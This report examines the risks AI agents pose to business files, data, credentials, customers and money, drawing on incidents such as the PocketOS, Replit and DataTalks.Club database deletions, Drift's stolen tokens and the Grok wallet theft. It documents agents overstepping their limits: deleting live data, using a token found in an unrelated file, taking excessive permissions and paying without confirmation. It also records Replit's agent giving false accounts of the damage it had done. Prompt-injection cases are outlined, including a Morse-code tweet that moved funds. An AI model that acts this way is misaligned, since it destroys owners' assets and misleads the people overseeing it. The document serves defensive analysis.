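# The risks AI agents pose to business files, data, credentials, customers and money

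## What changes when an AI system can act on a company's assets

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other software and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write and release code, answer customers, update records and sometimes make payments. A language model that isn't connected to other software produces only text, and a mistake in that text has no effect until a person relies on it. An agent can itself delete a database, publish a password or pay the wrong account by mistake. People who study these losses disagree about whether the main danger is companies giving agents too much access, attackers redirecting agents, or the agents' own poor judgement.

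The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A *tool* is a function the model can call to act outside its own text, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), an email sender or a payment service. Chatbots can also use tools, so the line between them and agents is blurred. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, involved a tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A product's list of tools therefore tells a manager more about whether it is an agent than its name does.

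### The agent loop

The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work, gives it access and answers for what it does. Once at work, the agent runs in a loop:

1. The software around the model sends it a block of text that holds the task, the deployer's standing instructions, a list of tools and whatever the agent has read so far.
2. The model replies. To act, it puts a tool call in the reply: a short structured request such as "refund, order 4417, 60 dollars".
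3. The surrounding software executes the call. To do so it presents the deployer's *credentials*, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system.
4. The result, perhaps a receipt or an error message, joins the text, and the model chooses again until it treats the task as finished or the software stops it.

The payment service in step 3 checks the key but cannot check the reason for the refund, so a mistaken request with a valid key looks the same as a correct one. In step 4, a web page or a customer's email enters the same stream of text as the deployer's instructions. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them.

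An agent's behavior is also less repeatable than that of ordinary software. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, notes that an agent may do the same task differently each time, even if it always finishes. A successful test run is therefore weaker evidence that later runs will go well than it would be for a conventional program.

### One refund, handled twice

*From Asking to Doing*, by Wharton Human-AI Research, says that with a chatbot "you decide what happens next". Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken. A chatbot that can't issue refunds can still look up the policy and draft a reply. It may misread the policy or promise money the shop doesn't owe, but no money moves until an employee opens the order and approves the refund, and the employee may notice that the kettle is four years old.

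That protection is incomplete, because words to a customer can bind a company. Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised, but the airline paid only after the customer went to a tribunal.

With a refund tool, the program becomes an agent that reads the complaint, finds the order, issues the refund and tells the customer. It can still make every error the chatbot could, and it can make new ones. It may refund somebody else's order. This is a *wrong target*, an action on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount. It may refund 2,400 dollars on a large order without the manager's signature that the shop's human staff would need. This is *unchecked authority*, a high-impact action taken without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. It may infer that the whole batch of kettles is faulty and refund every buyer. This is *goal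 overreach*, the pursuit of a task beyond the scope the agent was given. The complaint may also contain a line of invisible text that directs the money to a different card, which is prompt injection.

An employee at the end of the process could have stopped the chatbot's error. With the agent, someone would have had to act earlier. An engineer could have capped the tool at 100 dollars, or a manager could have insisted on approving large sums. Once the tool call goes through, the shop can only try to get its money back.

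### Authority, speed, scale and irreversibility

*Delegated authority* means the permissions a person or company gives an agent. The usual rule for limiting them is *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. Cisco Talos compares the agent to a new employee, whom no sensible firm would give access to all its data, and recommends that companies match an agent's access to an existing job role. The comparison is useful for setting permissions but less so for predicting behaviour, because an agent may try any access that gets the task done, whereas a new employee with too much access mostly leaves the excess unused.

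Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

An agent's mistakes can do more damage because it acts quickly and on many things at once, whereas a person who deletes the wrong folders one by one has time to notice. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which cloud software runs) and queued deletions that would have shut down AI training on hundreds of processors. The automated check stopped that too. Both near-misses happened at the company that builds the model, so they are evidence of what an agent may attempt, but little evidence of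 how often ordinary companies suffer losses.

The harm an error causes depends heavily on whether the deployer can reverse it. When Anthropic graded the severity of harmful actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, overwriting a scratch file in a local workspace scored 0 out of 10, deleting rows from the live database a business runs on scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. In its earlier study of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic judged that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

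Cisco Talos warns that an agent can destroy or expose data even when it completes its task successfully.

### Five kinds of business asset

A *business asset* is something of value that an agent can reach. Five kinds matter most:

| Asset | What an agent can do to it | Is the action reversible? | Who is hurt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and systems | Delete, overwrite or misconfigure them; stop running services | Often, if a backup exists that the agent could not reach | The deployer |
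| Data | Send it to the wrong party or publish it | No. The deployer can close the leak but cannot recall the copies | The people the data describe, or the deployer if the data are trade secrets |
| Credentials | Reveal them, use them for another purpose, create new ones with wider access | The deployer can replace a key quickly, but not undo what someone did with it | The deployer |
| Money | Pay, refund, buy, trade or run up bills | Sometimes, with the help of the bank or the recipient | The deployer, or the customer whose account it is |
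| Customers | Misinform them, make promises, refuse what they are owed | In part. A correction can follow, but a promise may already bind | The customer |

Credentials have little value in themselves, but they give access to the other four assets. A storage key gives access to files, and a database password gives access to records. With a payment key an agent can move money, and with a mail token it can write to customers in the company's name. A credential left where an agent can read it also makes the official list of the agent's tools misleading. An agent that has a shell and can read a file containing a key can do whatever the key permits, whether or not anyone intended that.

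*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) advises builders to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach. The advice comes from a project that rebuilds reported incidents offline and pairs each with a *matched control*, a copy of the test that lacks only the suspected cause.

### When the deployer is the victim

Much safety testing of agents asks whether an agent will help a criminal hurt third parties. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, turn to damage that an agent does to the organisation that deployed it, which they call the owner. In their model the owner has a set of resources, a trust boundary (the parties it is willing to deal with) and a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each state of affairs according to how good it is for the owner. The agent takes a series of actions, and these change the situation from *s₀* to *s′*. The series causes *owner-harm*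 if and only if

*U*(*s′*) < *U*(*s₀*), and at least one action in the series is a cause of the change from *s₀* to *s′*.

Two payments of the same amount can affect the owner's utility differently. A refund that the shop owes and a refund sent to a stranger both cost 60 dollars, but the owed refund keeps a customer and ends a dispute, so it need not leave the owner worse off.

The definition also compares the owner's position after the action with the position before it, not with what a competent clerk would have achieved. An agent that sells stock at half the obtainable price may still leave the owner better off than before, and so do no owner-harm. An agent that faithfully carries out a foolish order does owner-harm if the order leaves the owner worse off, because the definition covers losses regardless of who was at fault, and doesn't require a mistake or a missing permission.

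Zhang and Jiang distinguish direct owner-harm, where the agent is the immediate cause of the loss, from indirect owner-harm, where an attacker manipulates the agent into causing it. Their definitions overlap, because an agent tricked into paying a false invoice is still the immediate cause of the payment. The practical difference is whether an attacker took part.

Their eight categories fall on the five assets roughly as follows:

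| Category | What happens | Asset mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | The agent gives away passwords, keys or tokens | Credentials |
| Infrastructure exposure | It reveals or misconfigures networks and cloud permissions | Files and systems |
| Privacy exposure | It sends personal or confidential data to outsiders | Data |
| Inner circle leak | It reveals client lists, partner agreements or merger talks | Data, customers |
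| Asset destruction | It irreversibly deletes or corrupts data or settings | Files and systems |
| Exfiltration via tools | It smuggles data out through tools it has permission to use | Data |
| Hijacking | An attacker gains lasting control of the agent and acts with the owner's identity | Credentials, then any other |
| Unauthorised autonomy | It takes a consequential step without the human confirmation required | Money, customers |

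Some of these categories describe what the owner loses and others describe how the loss happens, so one event can belong to several. None is specific to money, so Zhang and Jiang had to add the label "financial harm" when they sorted the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents. Their example of Samsung employees pasting source code into ChatGPT in 2023 also doesn't meet their own definition, because the employees leaked the code themselves, without an agent acting.

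*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *realised harm*, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from harm that researchers have only shown to be possible. The reported deletion of a live database by a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, counts as realised harm. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, does not, because nobody documented a loss to a customer. By this definition, two of the three incidents that open Zhang and Jiang's paper look like weaker examples of harm, because both were security researchers' findings about what an attacker could do.

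Zhang and Jiang's most useful argument is that the same action can be routine for one owner and harmful for another. Forwarding an email to a law firm's address is routine for the firm's client, but it is a leak for a company that has never dealt with that address. Likewise, a payment to a given account may settle a real invoice for one owner and send another owner's money to a thief. Zhang and Jiang conclude that a filter which examines only the content of an action will miss some harm, however sophisticated it is, because the content doesn't show what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts with it, or which actions the owner has approved in advance.

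The argument is sound, but it proves only that some misses are unavoidable, not that they are common. In the paper's own test, a general-purpose language model without the three facts still flagged 16 of 27 harmful tasks. No vendor can supply those facts, so the company deploying the system has to write them down itself.

### How many companies use agents, and how closely people watch them

The best survey of American businesses measures the use of AI of any kind and has no question about agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in a two-week period, as of May 3, 2026. That share had risen to 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tracking page. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates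 a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. He also notes that, by order of the White House, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, which may affect later results.

These numbers are best treated as a rough upper limit on how many firms let AI act on their assets, since a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as one whose agents pay invoices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 66% of the firms using AI relied on it solely to augment tasks. The limit is not exact, because the same paper found employees using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

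*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Benaich (2026) cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey describes its respondents, not all firms.

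Usage records are firmer evidence, though each covers only one supplier. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found that 17.3% of the people active on its business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, against fewer than 1% on personal accounts. Use is also spreading beyond programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that from February 2026 the number of weekly Codex users at its corporate customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. That growth started from a very small base, and in Johnston and colleagues' data the average legal user still produced only 1.9% of their AI output with Codex. But legal and sales work can expose contracts and customer records, which is a different risk from exposing code, because a company can usually test code before release.

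Anthropic estimated from its sample of about a million tool calls that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% had a human involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are weak evidence of how a finance department supervises its agents, because Claude classified the calls from partial views of customers' systems and nearly half of them were for software engineering.

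Claude Code users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That interpretation is reasonable for code in progress, but interrupting helps much less once the agent has made a payment or sent an email.

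Even when an agent has to ask for approval, getting it is often a formality. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests turned off. The company then replaced the human check with an automated one by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

People are also delegating larger tasks to agents. In a small sample of personal Codex accounts, Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% of users in May 2026 delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, up from 2.1% in December 2025. Most business users still don't run several agents at once; about two-thirds never ran more than one at a time in the week the researchers examined.

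## How agents have destroyed files and exposed data and credentials

The best-documented losses so far are deletions, because several of the people affected published detailed accounts. In the three cases with the fullest record, at PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club, the owner eventually recovered the data from a copy that the agent had not destroyed. A spare copy does not help when an agent publishes data or a thief steals a credential, and those losses are also harder to measure.

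### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments, customers and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's database ran on Railway, a hosting service. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion on X a day later. Railway's version came from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each side had a reputation to protect, but their accounts fit together:

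1. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for a key that would let it do so, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
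4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software checked the token, found it valid and carried out the deletion at once.
5. The volume held the live database. The backups that Crane could see disappeared along with it. By his account the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent missed that the volume belonged to the live business. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and the live environment shared the volume. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't a log of what led the model to act. The agent's deletion request is better evidence, and it combined goal overreach,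 a wrong target and unchecked authority.

Crane also argued that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule it quoted back to him prohibited destructive "git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover a storage volume at a hosting company. A careful employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more to a database, so the episode still counts against the agent's judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the agent ignored a plain order.

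Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power and that nothing warned him of this when he created his. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but that Crane's had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's design had made the broadest choice the easiest. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane wanted a token that could only change web addresses, and the ones Abdelwahab described limited where a program could act but not what it could do there. Railway offered finer permissions only through a separate login system for outside apps.

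Railway also gave customers no way to undo a volume deletion that a program had sent directly, although they had 48 hours to undo one made in the dashboard. Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost*, after using the same command on the wrong volume and losing live data. An employee answered that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer describes the mistake as their own, so the missing undo was already a danger to people before an agent triggered the PocketOS deletion.

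### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on 25 April that it happened the previous afternoon, and he also described 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science gives the same date. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, implies that it happened on Saturday, apparently by counting from the day of Crane's post.

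Sources also differ on how much data survived, mainly because some don't cover the later recovery. When Crane wrote his post, he had restored his newest usable backup, which was three months old, and every booking and new customer since that backup was missing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported the loss on that basis. The outlet's follow-up within days, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data".

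PocketOS probably lost little or nothing permanently from the deleted database. Crane and Railway were in open dispute two days earlier, but both say the recovery worked. Neither published a record count to show that it was complete. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, still lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

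The reports also measure the length of the outage differently. The OECD entry gives 30 hours, but that is how long Crane had been waiting when he published his post, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. The missing data was unavailable for about two days. ABC News reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes, which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, counted from the moment he and Crane connected. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply in which Cooper said that the deletion should not have been possible. Most of the delay therefore came before the restoration work began.

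Recovery was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and a customer's token can't delete them. Crane couldn't have known that these would help him. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and its support staff had just told another customer, antjanlaban, that such a deletion was final. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April. A company without that audience might have waited longer, or been told that its data couldn't be recovered.

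The data was recovered, but its loss still disrupted the rental firms. On the Saturday morning, people came to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some new customers who had no account in the restored database.

On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions sent by a program would also be reversible for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says the company delayed the deletion of backups too.

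### Live systems that agents treated as safe to change

Nine months earlier, an agent had made a similar mistake on Replit, a platform for building software. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

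When its queries came back empty, the agent responded with destructive commands. It missed that the app used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin's team missed this too, and SaaStr admits they never imagined the two would be the same. The team had relied on instructions to protect the data, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr concludes that Replit at the time offered no way to enforce a freeze.

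The agent's advice nearly prevented recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and LatestLY (2025) reproduces his post of 18 July reporting that "the rollback did work". SaaStr calls the agent's claim deception, but its account also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a confident guess would explain the claim equally well.

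The agent's other statements were also unreliable. In July 2025, Fortune quoted it as saying that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", though SaaStr had been building the app for nine days. An owner who asks an agent how bad the damage is or whether it can be reversed should check the answer with the hosting company before acting on it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would do so next time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days began separating development databases from live ones.

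The deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering, took longer, and its owner had several chances to stop it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes the night of 26 February 2026 almost minute by minute. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. It relies on a *state file*, which lists the real systems it manages. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

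Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that record of his existing systems, Terraform began to build a second copy of them. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.

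The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the clean-up piece by piece and would run `terraform destroy` instead, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command should have removed the duplicates, but the agent overlooked that its own unpacking had replaced the earlier list with the old one. As a result, the command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

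Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion command was dangerous because the missing file was back by then.

The hosting company again recovered the data. AWS's records showed that a backup had run at two that morning, but Grigorev couldn't open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see. They restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers, and the whole platform held two and a half years of coursework. Until AWS found the copy, Grigorev thought the records of older courses might be permanently lost.

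Grigorev blames himself for delegating commands he should have reviewed and for trusting backups he had never fully tested. At the start, Claude had sensibly advised him to keep the new website's systems separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude later missed the specific danger of the command.

### Files on a personal computer

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence is weaker than for the cases above, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a post that its author has since deleted, and uses the word "allegedly".

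The reported mechanism is, however, specific and technically credible. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing past prices of stock options. As part of that work, it had to rebuild a testing environment that contained *directory junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but only point to folders elsewhere. A safe clean-up removes only the pointer, but the agent's clean-up treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the working files and deleted what it found. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French developers' site Developpez.com, adds that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself.

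This error differs from the one at PocketOS. The agent had good reason to delete things and chose the right folder, but it didn't know where the folder led. Human programmers have made the same mistake with links for decades, and checking for junctions before deleting would have prevented this one.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of each file. SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable. Git keeps this history by default in a hidden folder inside the project, so an uncontrolled deletion can erase it too, although many developers think of Git as a backup. The history is protected from such accidents only if the developer also copies it to another machine, and other Reddit users criticised the developer for not having done so.

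Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the whole syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, in November 2026. The agent was supposed to renumber pages. The job didn't require removing any documents, and working on copies would have kept the originals safe. The agent apologised for its "carelessness", which doesn't identify the command or assumption that went wrong.

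Cases like these two matter to businesses because many employees keep important work on their own machines. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club each had a hosting company with its own reasons to keep spare copies, but there may be no such company for files on a laptop. A file that an agent deletes with a typed command usually bypasses the recycle bin, so recovery depends on whether the owner had set up a backup or a synchronising service that keeps old versions, and whether the agent could also reach those copies.

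### Data that agents showed to the wrong people

An agent can expose data without an attacker's involvement, although attackers can also cause leaks through prompt injection. In the leaks known as PixelLeak (2026), coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to public code repositories, where anyone on the internet could see them.

A coding agent that changes a web page may take a screenshot to check that the page looks right or to show a reviewer what it did. If the page is internal, the screenshot may contain customer names, sales figures or messages, and the agent may expose them by uploading the screenshot to a repository without realizing that the repository is public. Common tools that scan code for passwords before an upload look for patterns in text, so they may miss a password that is visible in an image.

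Deleting the picture later doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can remain in Git's history and other people may already have copied it. The deployer can still make the repository private and replace any credential the picture showed.

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed wrong advice from an AI agent and made a change that let engineers inside the company see company and user data they had no permission to see. The employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

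The agent's only unauthorised act was to publish text, which seems like one of the least dangerous things an agent can do. It never touched the data or their permissions. An employee with legitimate access made the change, so a rule requiring approval only for the agent's database changes would have missed this incident. The only chance to catch the bad advice before others saw it was to have the engineer approve the post first, and even then the engineer would have had to spot the error. Meta could easily restore the permissions, but whether any data left the company depended on what the engineers did during those two hours.

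### The theft of Drift's tokens

Agents also put credentials at risk merely by holding them. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected Drift to other business software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an access token to that company's account.

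In August 2025 intruders used stolen Drift tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's threat intelligence group estimated that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and may have affected more than 700 organisations. Investigators found that the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

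The attackers' requests to Salesforce carried valid tokens from an approved application, so they didn't need to trick the chat agent. Its language model made no bad choice, and a company that reviewed every conversation Drift had with its customers would have seen nothing wrong. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well AI agents behave, and the same attack could work against any supplier that stores its customers' credentials. It is still relevant to someone choosing an agent, because agents are more useful when they can access more systems, and a supplier that serves hundreds of companies holds credentials for all of them in one place.

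The intruders then searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet security company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token. To recover, the affected companies mostly had to find out which secrets the stolen records contained and replace each one.

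### The Swedish television season

The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error for the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but headlines in 2026 blamed an AI agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* uses the word "reportedly", but the rest of the headline states without qualification that an agent had access to the production server and wiped the season.

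"Human error" can mean that a person deleted the files without an agent, or that a person gave an agent access it should never have had and the agent deleted them. Grigorev's account of DataTalks.Club would fit the second meaning, since he takes the blame for a command that Claude issued. Companies have a reason to prefer the phrase when the agent is their own product, as in Amazon's dispute with press reports about an outage linked to its coding agent Kiro. To judge whether an agent caused a loss, a reader needs to know who or what issued the damaging command, whose credential it used, and whether a log supports the answer.

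Such facts usually emerge after the first wave of coverage, and fewer people see the corrections than the original story. Anyone who counted losses from the first week's reports would wrongly record PocketOS as a permanent loss of three months' data and the Swedish season as the work of an agent. An agent's apology can also mislead, because it is quotable and looks like an admission by the party responsible. Replit's agent was wrong about the damage it had done, and a company that believed it would have given up on data it could still recover.

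## How agents have lost money and failed customers

Documented losses of money are much rarer than documented deletions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the project that rebuilds reported incidents, found 199 that met its criteria. Only 10 involved payments or trading, and 5 involved agents that deal with customers. The two payment losses with the fullest public record both concern cryptocurrency, where transfers are public and can't be cancelled. Most of the evidence on ordinary invoices, refunds and purchases comes from experiments.

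### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000, an account on X and permission to do anything. Strangers then created a memecoin named after the agent and put about 5% of the supply in its wallet. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value depends almost entirely on attention. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them to people who begged it for money.

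On Sunday 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to treat an uncle's tetanus. That was about $320. The agent sent 52,439,283 tokens, which was every one it had. Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, explains the mistake this way:

1. The agent's session had crashed hours earlier, because a tool call contained a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed.
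2. Pash couldn't reload the session, so he started a new one. The agent's notes and personality files survived. Its knowledge of the 52 million tokens had existed only in the old conversation.
3. He told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier messages. It recovered the habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already held so many.
4. It bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It treated the whole balance as the purchase it had just made, and sent everything.

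The software saved important facts to disk only when a conversation grew too long, and this one crashed before that point.

Some observers preferred a simpler explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent a thousand times the 52,439 tokens it intended. Chloe (2026), in *Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, sets out both versions. Pash's fits the facts better because it explains why the amount matched the agent's entire holding, which a misplaced decimal would do only by coincidence. The figure of 52,439 is just the amount sent with the last three digits removed, so its precision doesn't support the decimal theory. The agent's own post doesn't help, since the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars".

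*Replication of Agentic Security Events* treats the case as a transfer in the wrong unit. When the researchers rebuilt it, one of OpenAI's recent models made no overpayment in 60 repeated sessions, and only an older, weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, made the error. They conclude that current models no longer make this mistake. The test is good evidence about misread units, but if Pash is right, the cause was a forgotten balance, which the test doesn't include.

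Press reports value the tokens at between $250,000 and $442,000, mainly because the price moved so quickly. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) gives $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the time of the transfer and almost $550,000 later. The crypto news site HodlFM gave $250,000 in a post on X and $441,788 in its article.

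The lower figure is probably closer to the value at the time of the transfer. HodlFM's post says the coin crashed and then rebounded to a total value of more than $8 million. Five per cent of that is a little over $400,000, so the higher figure looks like the value after the rebound. Pash also says the coin recovered to above its earlier value within an hour.

The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at the quoted price. Pash had paid nothing for most of the tokens, and the publicity brought in trading fees. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. A company whose agent overpays a supplier can't expect publicity to make up the loss.

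### The transfer from Grok's wallet

Nobody attacked Lobstar Wilde, but in May 2026 an outsider took tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The theft depended on a second program, Bankrbot, which moves cryptocurrency for people who post instructions on X.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights on Bankr's service. An attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot, which then sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, out of the wallet.

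In this prompt injection, Grok only decoded a message, which is a normal thing to ask of a chatbot. Bankrbot then treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. A company could create the same weakness in its accounts department if one agent summarised suppliers' emails and a second paid whatever the summary described as approved. Someone who reviewed each agent separately might find nothing wrong with either.

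According to Bankless, a user had already manipulated Grok in March 2025 to get about 4 ether, another cryptocurrency, out of the same wallet, and Bankr responded by making its program ignore Grok. The company later rewrote the program and left that block out, so the May theft depended on an ordinary lapse in software maintenance as well as on two agents that could be tricked. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr has since added a stricter block.

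Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and says that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. An agent with an X account can therefore end up holding money even if nobody at the company that runs it decided that it should. Bankr also offered account owners a switch to turn off commands sent through replies on X, but this only helps owners who know the wallet exists.

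A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20% was worth about $31,000 to $40,000 at the reported prices, and what would happen to it was still under discussion. Recovery depended on whoever held the money agreeing to return it, because the network could not reverse the transfer.

### Agents that buy from fake shops

In August 2025 the browser security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet added the watch to the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and paid without asking. In others it stopped at the checkout and left the user to complete the purchase, or it stopped because the site looked suspicious.

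Guardio's fake shop fooled Comet by looking like a real one, without any hidden instructions. However, the testers led Comet to the site, so the experiment skipped the stage at which a search engine or a browser's blocklist might have kept it away. The experiment showed that an agent could complete a purchase at a fraudulent shop, but not how often one would find such a shop on its own. No customer lost money in the test.

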